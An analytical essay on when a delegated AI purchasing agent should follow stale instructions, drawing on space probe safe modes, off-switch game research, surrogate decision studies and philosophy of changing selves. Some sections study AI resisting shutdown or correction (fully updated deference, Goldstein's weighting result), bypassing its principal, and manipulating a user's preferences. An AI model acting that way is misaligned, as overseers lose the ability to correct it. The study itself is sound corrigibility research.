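NASA's New Horizons probe had different rules for different parts of its mission. On July 4, 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, its main computer overloaded while compressing images and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode, and engineers lost contact for 81 minutes. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, so each question and answer took about nine hours. The team got the probe working normally again on July 7, in time for the main flyby sequence, and gave up about 30 minor observations.

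For the flyby itself, engineers had set the software to fix any fault as well as it could and rejoin the timetable without stopping to contact Earth. New Horizons was moving at about 50,000 kilometers an hour and could not turn around. The mission missed 30 observations during a three-day pause in early July, but if that pause had begun on July 14, it would have missed almost everything it had traveled nine years to see.

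Protective modes can also do harm because their designers planned for a different problem. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The cause remains uncertain. Simulations after the loss suggested that a propellant leak could have set the probe spinning, and NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) considers how the probe's own protection would then have responded wrongly.

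### Working out whether to wait

Whether the agent should act or wait depends on how much harm each choice would do if it were a mistake. Let p be the probability that the principal still wants the instruction carried out, which the agent might estimate from the instruction's age and whatever else it knows. Let H be the harm from acting if the principal no longer wants this, and w the harm from delay if the principal still does. Assume for now that waiting will reveal whether the principal still wants it.

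Acting now does harm only if the instruction is stale, so its expected cost is (1 − p)H. Waiting is costly only if the instruction still holds, so its expected cost is pw. The agent should therefore act now only when

pw > (1 − p)H

With p = 0.9 and H = 50, acting has an expected loss of 5. If w = 4, waiting has an expected loss of 3.6, so the agent should wait. If w = 6, the expected loss from waiting is 5.4, so the agent should act. The two expected losses are equal when w is about 5.6.

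The inequality also explains why probes keep going during critical events. If stopping a plan that is still right would do 20 times as much harm as continuing one that is wrong, continuing is better whenever the plan has more than about a 5% chance of still being right.

In the clinic example, a question and its answer take 40 days. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the charity still wants diesel, and reselling ten unwanted generators would lose $50,000. The expected loss from buying now is then $5,000. If the only cost of waiting is a $4,000 price rise, the agent should wait. If the clinics would also have to spend $2,000 on hired generators in the meantime, waiting would cost $6,000 and the agent should buy.

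The agent can decide separately for each clinic. One whose vaccine refrigerator is about to lose power might need its generator now, while the other nine can wait. If the agent had a right to cancel the order that limited the loss to $10,000, the expected cost of acting would fall to $1,000, and the agent should buy even when waiting would cost only $4,000.

Waiting is less useful if an answer may never come. Let r be the chance of a reply by the deadline, and suppose that the agent will go ahead if it hears nothing, and that silence tells it nothing about the charity's wishes. It should then act now when

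pw > r(1 − p)H

If r is one half, the right-hand side falls from $5,000 to $2,500, so the agent should buy at once even when w is $4,000. This result is uncomfortable because it gives the most freedom to agents whose principals are hardest to reach. The charity can reduce the problem by improving the link or by naming a stand-in who can answer sooner.

The inequality also needs a limit on how small p can be. If the agent thought there was only a 20% chance that the charity still wanted diesel, under the original formula it should buy whenever waiting would cost more than $200,000. But by then the agent would probably have lost its authority under American agency law, and a large w does not restore it outside an emergency. The inequality also gives the agent no authority to switch to solar panels.

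The agent's estimates may also be biased, since an agent eager to finish the job can easily exaggerate the harm from delay. Mission teams avoid this by deciding in advance which events are critical. The charity could do the same, for instance by telling the agent not to pause the last shipment that can get through before the rains close the road.

### Giving a probe goals

A list of commands can fail if conditions differ from what the engineers expected. In May 1999, NASA tested an alternative on Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out new technology. Engineers gave a program called Remote Agent a set of goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine for certain periods. The program made its own timed plan, carried it out and looked for faults. When engineers simulated a camera that would not switch off, the program made a new plan that accounted for the fault.

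A real fault also occurred during the first run. The ion engine did not shut down when it should have, because one part of the program had missed a signal from another and was waiting for it indefinitely. The error depended on such unlucky timing that it had not appeared in ground tests, although NASA researchers had found the same kind of error in a different part of the program two years earlier. The engineers stopped the experiment and identified the cause within hours. They judged a repeat so unlikely that they ran a second test on May 21 without correcting the error. Together, the two runs met all the experiment's objectives.

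Goals give an agent more room to adapt without exceeding its mandate. If the charity had asked for "reliable power within this budget", the agent could have bought solar panels when fuel prices doubled. But the charity would have to trust the agent with a much wider range of choices, and a fault in its planning could lead to purchases that nobody had considered. Even a well-chosen goal can become outdated. Remote Agent could plan around a stuck camera, but it could not discover that the scientists had lost interest in asteroids.

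### Where the comparison with probes breaks down

Mission teams can prepare for trouble far more thoroughly than most principals. Before the Uranus flyby, they ran what NASA calls a dress rehearsal, using the probe and the ground stations. They also identified five possible equipment failures that particularly concerned them. For one of the two motors that aimed the cameras, they wrote a complete alternative sequence and kept it ready. For the other, they only planned how they would write one, because a good substitute was hard to design. The clinic charity has no second depot to practice on, and it would struggle to list everything that might change its mind.

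When a probe pauses, the harm also falls mostly on its own mission, but a purchasing agent that enters a safe state may leave patients without power or a supplier without payment. The charity should therefore decide who will look after those patients and suppliers during the pause.

The biggest difference is what the agent is uncertain about. A mission's aims seldom change in flight, and when they do, the people who change them know that the probe needs new commands. For Cassini, p was essentially the chance that the planned burn was still right for the spacecraft's condition and position. The clinic agent's p may instead be the chance that a board of trustees still prefers diesel, which the agent can't find out by checking its own equipment.

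## Acting on what the principal would now want

An agent can only try to predict a board's wishes. The clinic agent may have years of the board's minutes and emails, and perhaps its newest members' election statements. It can use these to form a predicted will, its estimate of what the charity would tell it to do today. If the estimate clearly favors solar, following a two-month-old message to buy diesel can seem overly literal.

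The argument for acting on the estimate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mandate exists to serve the principal's will.
2. What matters is the principal's will at the time the agent acts.
3. The agent can estimate that will more accurately than the old instruction expresses it.
4. The agent should therefore act on its estimate.

The first premise is roughly right, although suppliers and clinics also plan around a mandate. The second is harder to defend, because people sometimes give an instruction in order to bind themselves later. The third is a factual claim that researchers can test. Even if all three hold, the conclusion also assumes that the agent can tell how accurate its estimate is. The agent will usually have to judge this itself, and if it is wrong about the charity, it may also be wrong about its own accuracy.

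### Instructions as evidence

The best case for the argument comes from research on assistance games. In these models, a human and an AI share the goal of giving the human what they want, but the AI doesn't know what that is. The AI treats the human's instructions only as evidence of their preferences and weighs them with everything else it has observed.

One might expect such an AI to overrule people whenever it thought it knew better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved that under certain conditions it would let them stop it instead. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative and the robot is unsure which. The robot has three choices:

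- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if U is positive. By waiting, the robot keeps the good outcomes and swaps the bad ones for 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could turn out either way. The gain from waiting, compared with the next best choice, is

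Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0)}

In the earlier example, the clinic agent is 90% sure the charity still wants the ten generators, and the order would lose $50,000 if it doesn't. If the order is worth $20,000 when wanted, buying now is worth $13,000 on average and waiting for the charity to decide is worth $18,000. The $5,000 difference is the same expected loss as before.

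This result depends on the human choosing well. If the charity is equally likely to err whichever answer is right, waiting still beats buying as long as it errs less than about 22% of the time. If the agent were 99% sure about diesel instead of 90%, the charity would have to err less than about 2.5% of the time. An agent that is completely certain has a reason to wait only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent is sometimes right not to defer to the human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

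Later work supports the link between doubt and deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is less than fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is very unsure what people want has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful.

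The game also assumes that the human's answer is free and immediate. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results fail if human feedback has a cost. The clinic agent, for instance, would buy without asking if waiting cost more than $5,000. The proof therefore protects a principal in the same room much more than one who is 20 days away.

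### How well people predict one another

There is good medical evidence on the third premise. When a patient can no longer make decisions, American clinicians usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in an imagined illness and separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 such studies, covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin.

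The accuracy of surrogates' predictions varies widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. It is also unclear whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand helps. The 2006 review found that it did not improve predictions, but two 1990s studies in the dementia review linked it to higher accuracy. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. An AI agent that reads more of its principal's files could likewise become more willing to guess without guessing more accurately.

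A high score can mean little when nearly all patients give the same answer. In a study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted 96% of patients' answers correctly when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Only one of the five refusals was predicted by the patient's surrogate. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

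An agent can predict its principal's wishes correctly most of the time and still fail to detect stale instructions. If a charity changes its mind in one month out of ten, an agent that always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time but will miss every change.

Knowing the patient well may also help less than expected. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) compared surrogates with a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both scored above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than average.

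The rule ignores everything individual about the patient, so it is wrong about anyone with unusual wishes. An AI agent using the same method could be right fairly often, but, like the judge in Joseph Pulitzer's case, it would risk substituting a typical principal's wishes for those of its actual principal.

### Is the prediction better than the instruction?

The surrogates' 68% accuracy doesn't transfer directly to the clinic agent. Most of the scenarios concerned life-saving treatment, and charities publish more about their buying policies than most people say about the treatment they would want in a coma, so an AI agent may do better than a spouse. But the surrogates were predicting answers to hypothetical questions. Their accuracy can't be checked once patients are incapacitated, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and under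 stress.

Suppose the agent's prediction has a 68% chance of matching what the charity wants today. In the earlier model of sudden changes, with one change every 100 days on average, the chance that an instruction still holds falls below 68% after 39 days. From then on, the third premise is true, and the agent's prediction is a better guide than the instruction.

But this assumes that the agent can track changes in the charity's wishes, which is the hard part. If one principal in five later reverses a yes-or-no choice, the old instruction is still right 80% of the time. A predictor that correctly predicted 68% of the original choices, and has no information about what has changed since, is now right only 61% of the time. It would be more accurate than the instruction only if more than half of the principals had reversed their choice. So even a quite old instruction can be a better guide than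 a prediction based on equally old evidence.

An agent therefore has good reason to trust its prediction over the instruction only when it has seen something new. Even then, it should keep counting the instruction as evidence. An agent that correctly combines the instruction with its other evidence should on average do at least as well as it would with the instruction alone, but only if its model of its principal is sound.

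### When no message can change the agent's mind

The off-switch result depends on the AI having something left to learn. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes what may happen when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is right and believes people know. If they try to switch it off, it has a reason to let them, since they will pursue the right goal and its own guess may be wrong. But it would do better to keep running, learn from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

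Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It asks people what the color is and accepts their answer, but nothing they say can persuade it to stop making paperclips.

A less extreme version could affect the clinic agent. Suppose it has read all the files and is 99.9% sure that the board wants solar. It also believes that one message in a hundred says the opposite of what the board means. A message then arrives ordering diesel. By Bayes' rule, the agent should still be 91% sure that the board wants solar and that the message is a mistake. If mistakes are independent, a second message ordering diesel would reduce its confidence in solar to about 9%. But if the agent blames something persistent, such as a clerk who keeps using an old form, it could dismiss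 every further message for the same reason.

Astral Codex Ten also reports a short debate between Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the objection originated. Russell replies that an AI should never become certain of something false unless its designers ruled out the truth from the start, and that while it has any doubt, it will ask before doing anything that might be harmful. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain.

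The disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's point is more worrying for an agent that is out of reach, because a long wait for each answer means that asking will sooner stop seeming worthwhile.

Models can be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the cause is a single sign error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the kind of assistance game that the off-switch result relies on. In the example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. There is a 10% chance that a programming error makes the AI count the −50 as +54.

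The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of cases this loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs everything the AI can earn in the other cases. Adding an off switch does not help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. Even an order that perfectly reveals the true preference only makes the faulty AI more confident that it is about to earn 54.

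Carey then gives the AI a fixed rule to shut down whenever the human says so. The human can now order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. A faulty AI may still find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. But the rule requires only one small part of the system to be correct, whereas the off-switch proof requires the AI's whole model of human preferences to be sound. A bank that refuses payments above the charity's limit gives similar protection, even if the clinic agent has misunderstood what the charity wants.

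### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An agent with a good model should sometimes act without asking. The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that an AI may then have a reason to bypass even a fully rational human.

In their main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is of an old or a new type. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

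| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. The user does best to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user can infer that any question is about new code, and gives the same answers as before. The average payoff rises to 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs old code on version 2.0, where it fails.

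Giving the user more information can make an AI assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, the assistant asks about both types of code when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Allowing limited communication can also reduce deference. But if the assistant can report everything it has seen, always deferring becomes one of the best policies again.

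The charity knows its aims and its agent knows the local prices, stocks and roads, but neither knows both. If the agent sends only "Buy now?", the charity has to answer without knowing what the agent has seen. A full report would let the charity decide for itself, but with a 20-day lag, prices may have changed by the time its answer arrives.

Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what the human wants. People may want to make a decision themselves even if someone else could predict it, and a model that scores only the result can't represent this.

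### The queen's dinner

An example from research on corrigible AI quantifies what people lose when others act on their wishes and ignore their orders. A queen rates pizza at +80, cake at +10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring the dish she ordered only 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the other dishes 17.75% of the time, so her dinners have an average value of 44.5.

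Her power over dinner is the difference between this and what she would get if her orders came from randomly chosen tastes. All three dishes would then be equally likely, and the average dinner would be worth 13.3 by her real tastes, so her power is about 31. With servants who always bring what she orders, the average value of her dinner rises to 70 and her power to just under 57.

Now suppose the servants read her face and always bring her favorite dish, whatever she orders. She gets pizza every night, worth 80, so her dinners are better than before. But her orders no longer affect what she eats, and her power is 0. (To separate the effect of her orders from that of her expression, the measure imagines the servants reading someone else's tastes in her face. Her dinner is then random whether she orders pizza or not.)

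Serving what she seems to want goes wrong when the servants misread her. If they were right 68% of the time, like the medical surrogates, and otherwise brought one of the other two dishes at random, her dinners would be worth 48 on average. They would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than servants who follow her orders. And if they decided that she secretly liked broccoli, she could not correct them by ordering pizza.

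The measure is better as an illustration than as a goal for an AI, since its inventor has found that an AI built to maximize it could have reason to ruin the world. It is also a stronger argument against ignoring orders than against guessing when no recent order is available. If the clinic agent acts on a guess but changes course as soon as the charity writes, the charity keeps some control. How much depends on what the agent can still reverse when the letter arrives. If the agent has spent the whole budget on solar panels, a letter asking for diesel comes too late.

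### What predictions are good for

One response is to build deference in separately instead of deriving it from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five goals, including deference, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth, and ranks them so strictly that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that this works in the partially observable off-switch game. An agent built this way would obey an order to stop even if it was sure the order was a mistake. But ranking deference first doesn't settle what deference means when the charity is silent and its last message is two months old.

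During that silence, the agent can use its predictions in ways that leave the decision with the charity. It can fill gaps in the mandate. For example, if the charity asked for generators without giving a size, the agent should choose the size it thinks the charity would want. It can also collect solar quotes and draft both orders, so that the board can decide with a one-word reply. If the prediction is wrong, the charity has lost only a little of the agent's time.

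Predictions also help the agent choose which questions to ask. Suppose the link comes up for a minute, long enough for the agent to ask one question. The agent estimates a 30% chance that the board no longer wants diesel, with $50,000 at stake, and a 50% chance that the board would prefer a different delivery schedule, with $2,000 at stake. The expected losses are $15,000 and $1,000, so the agent should ask about diesel, even though a schedule change is more likely.

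A prediction of what the principal would now want can also justify stopping, but under American agency law it does not justify buying something else instead. In the surrogate studies, even close relatives often predicted wrongly, which supports this caution.

The charity might still want the agent to act on its predictions, and it can say so in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that patients could state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a chosen surrogate or a statistical prediction decide their treatment. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using algorithms to predict what patients want, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use the predictions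 to deny patients expensive care. The charity should likewise ask who gains if its agent's predictions favor one option, especially if the company that supplied the agent also sells solar panels.

Before granting that permission, the charity could test the agent. Before each check-in, the agent would write down what it expected the charity to say, and the charity would compare this with its actual answer. The agent would need to do better than always predicting that nothing had changed, and to catch at least some of the real changes. A 90-day job with a check-in every ten days provides only about nine comparisons, so the charity would probably need records from several jobs to tell skill from luck.

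## Earlier, present and later wishes: whose instruction counts

Even with a perfect forecast of the charity's wishes, the agent would still need to know whose wishes have authority. Suppose the clinic agent knows exactly how the board is changing. Since the board ordered diesel, two members have left, and the present board leans towards solar but has not voted. An election next month will bring in a board that firmly wants solar and will have to run whatever the agent buys for the next 15 years. Philosophers have mostly discussed conflicts between earlier and later wishes within a single person's life, through promises and medical directives.

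### The Russian who distrusted his older self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and says that he releases her from the promise.

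Most people think that whoever receives a promise can cancel it, whatever its content. Parfit compares this to a general's authority over troops. If the general tells them to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when a person's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker who asked a friend to withhold cigarettes begs for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit concludes that the Russian's wife can believe he is unable to release her from her promise only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made it to someone else.

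Parfit's account of personal identity allows for this. On his view, a person's survival over time consists in links such as memory, character and intention. When these links have weakened enough, it can make sense to speak of an earlier self and a later one. The wife may believe that she owes loyalty to the young man she married and that he no longer exists to release her from her promise. Her promise would then be like one made to a friend, who has since died, to help his children.

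*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) turns this reasoning against Parfit. If the older man is so different from the younger that he cannot cancel a promise made to him, then the younger man has no right to give away the older man's land. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, which should weaken her obligation. And since the husband has kept many of his memories and traits, he should keep some of his right to release her. Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* replies to Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, even if no deep fact about identity makes them so.

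The example also appeals partly because the peasants would benefit. If a greedy young landowner made his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and then became generous in middle age, the case would have the same structure, but probably fewer people would want her to refuse him.

Parfit's view fits a charity better than a marriage in one respect. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares a person's survival to that of a nation, which involves only continuities, such as those of its people and political system. A charity can likewise survive while every member of its board changes. But the wife made her promise to a particular man, whereas the agent received its mandate from the charity, whose rules pass the board's powers to each new board. The old board therefore has no special claim on the agent's loyalty. Beck's objection applies here too, since buying diesel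 generators would commit later boards to 15 years of fuel bills.

### Binding oneself before a crisis

In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is a document in which patients who are well ask for treatment in a future crisis even if they refuse it at the time. It is named after Ulysses (Odysseus), who sailed past the Sirens tied to the mast, with his crew under orders to ignore his pleas. Ruhr-Universität Bochum gives the example of people with bipolar disorder, who may spend a lot of money during manic episodes. They can describe in advance the behavior that should lead to their admission, so that a partner or friend can watch for it.

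Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) describes a case in which a patient's earlier decision did not bind. The patient, J.S., agreed to try an experimental medication. He had to stop his usual drugs first, and he then became psychotic and refused the new one. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override this refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his old medication, he begged for another chance.

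*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on such directives. Thirty-eight mentioned greater autonomy for patients as a reason to use them, while 26 mentioned reduced autonomy as a reason not to. Fifteen questioned whether a past self's wishes should take priority over a present self's, and just one raised the risk that a directive might go out of date. Only seven articles included empirical evidence for their conclusions, so these counts are better evidence of what scholars worry about than of how well the directives work.

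Both sides appeal to autonomy because they have different selves in mind. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes that a person has authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as their earlier will expresses the values they still hold later better than their later will does. A manic patient who is spending the money for a secure home may still value having one, in which case the contract holds. The middle-aged Russian no longer holds his socialist values, so it is hard to see how his youthful will could express his present values better than what he says now.

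The same test works for instructions to an agent. The old board might have written, "If a blockade begins, ignore any order from us in the first week to triple the fuel reserves." A frightened board would still want reliable, affordable power, and the earlier instruction would serve that aim better than its panicked order. But if the old board had written, "Ignore any later switch to solar," the clause should not bind a board that had thought about emissions and come to care about them. The solar clause is closer to the arrangements discussed in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, which would override even a competent change of mind.

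### Dworkin, Dresser and Margo

Patients who recover from a manic episode can say whether they are glad that others followed their directive, but people with advanced dementia usually cannot. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student found remarkably happy. She enjoyed mystery novels, although she jumped between pages at random, and she painted much the same picture repeatedly. Dworkin imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

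Dworkin thinks doctors should respect the document. People have an interest in pleasant experiences, but they also have what he calls critical interests, which are interests in making their lives a success by their own standards. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around those standards. Margo can no longer do this, so her present enjoyment is not a new decision that could cancel the old one. Her earlier decision stands because nobody capable of revoking it has done so.

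Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, answers in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents may know little about what dementia will be like and cannot revise their choice once they find out. She adds that many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumes. In her view, Margo is visibly happy, and letting her die would serve interests that she no longer understands. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has since argued that some people with dementia can still value things even though they can't plan their lives around them. If so, Dworkin is wrong to draw the line at the ability to plan.

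The strongest of these objections, the one about ignorance, applies to instructions of every kind. The old board chose diesel without knowing how it would feel about fuel bills five years later. But unlike Margo, the charity can still revise its decision. Dworkin's argument depends on there being no later competent decision, so a proper vote for solar would override the diesel order even on his view. The case for following the old order would be stronger if infighting had left the charity unable to hold a valid meeting for months.

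### Three boards, four answers

The three boards might score the options as follows, with 0 for buying nothing.

| Board | Diesel for every clinic | Solar for every clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The board that ordered diesel | +10 | −2 |
| The present board | +4 | +6 |
| The incoming board | −2 | +10 |

If the board that gave the mandate has authority, the agent should buy diesel. Following that board makes the charity predictable and lets it finish projects that take longer than one board's term. But the board's authority came from an office its members may no longer hold. If an order outranked later ones just because it came first, the charity could never correct a mistake.

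If the present board has authority, the agent should stop relying on diesel once it knows that the board no longer wants it. American agency law comes closest to this answer, although the board's leaning does not authorize solar until the board communicates it. But a present mood may be a bad guide to a long commitment, as the manic spender illustrates. The present board will also be gone in a month and will never have to pay for a repair.

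The incoming board will live with the result, which seems a good reason to listen to it. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends a future self's "right to an open present", meaning a claim to pursue its own principles when its time comes. This is a stronger reason to leave the incoming board some money and some choices than to take orders from it now. People who have not yet taken office cannot instruct the agent, and in a real case the election might still go differently. A later self may also approve too easily, because people often get used to whatever they have.

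As a compromise, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. With equal weights, solar wins by about 4.7 to 4. If the old board gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, diesel wins by 5.5 to 3.

The choice of scale matters just as much. If the old board's scores were twice as large, diesel would win even with equal weights, by about 7.3 to 4. The minutes don't show whether one board's +10 means the same as another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that many people accept trading benefits within one life but think it wrong to do so between lives. Successive boards contain different people, so weighing their wishes against each other needs a justification that weighing one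 person's plans against each other may not.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied Pettigrew's approach to corrigible AI. An AI that gives weight to the goals it would have after a correction has some reason to accept the correction, but that may not be enough to make it accept. Suppose a goal scores 10 when the AI pursues it and 0 otherwise. If the AI resists correction, its present and later goals are the same and both score 10, but if it accepts, only its later goals score 10. Resisting therefore scores at least as well however the AI weights its present and later goals, because its choice determines which later goals will exist.

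The clinic agent has a similar power over the charity's later wishes, since buying diesel may itself lead the incoming board to prefer it.

### When the agent can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem formally. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instruction.

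The example gets worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her earlier self.

Standard models score an AI's actions by one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change with the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and may change in response to the AI's actions. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best according to every state the person could reach.

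They illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the AI shows him at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it would get by leaving him alone.

In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate, and then keep him there because he once wanted it.

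Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should aim for:

| Notion | Whose view the AI uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each step | It converts Bob for the sake of his later approval |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | It permits any influence that leaves the person pleased |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | It entrenches old wishes or traps Derek in a life he hates |
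| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would have developed without the AI | It can still trap Derek, and cannot help people improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's view at each step, with no influence allowed on how it develops | It often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's view of the current step only | It serves clickbait and plans poorly |
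| Privileged reward | One view that somebody has chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could reach, each of which must rate the plan at least as good as inaction | It often permits only inaction |

The last notion is the most cautious. It considers only plans that no reachable self would rate below inaction, and looks for one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Neither diesel nor solar for every clinic would pass, because each scores −2 with one of the boards. If scores rise in proportion to the number of clinics, splitting the clinics equally between diesel and solar would score +4, +5 and +4, so all three boards would prefer this to buying nothing. But if the old and incoming boards each scored their own choice at +4 and the other at −6, no split would satisfy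 both, so the agent would buy nothing and the clinics would go without power.

The eight notions fail for the same reason. A system that allows influence needs a way to tell good influence from bad, and a system that forbids all influence can do very little. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not be enough to tell them apart, because a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable.

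Tan and colleagues suggest that the people affected by an assistant agree on standards for its role, and that the assistant be aligned with those standards instead of with someone's preferences at a given moment. For the clinic agent, such a standard could let the present board give orders while requiring the agent to protect the incoming board's ability to change course. This approach doesn't need a single formula, but the people affected still have to agree on the standard.

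### A change of heart or a slip

So far, each self has had definite wishes, but real people give different answers to the same question within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each person took part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, which could span two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers analyzed responses from the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

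Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Models predicting people's choices did worse on the least stable participants than on the most stable, by 16 percentage points for one model and 5 for another. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed after training.

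Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They might have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they might have been tired, in which case it should probably prefer the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and also need to learn people's reasons. The study used laypeople and imaginary patients, so it does not show how often a board would reverse a real purchase.

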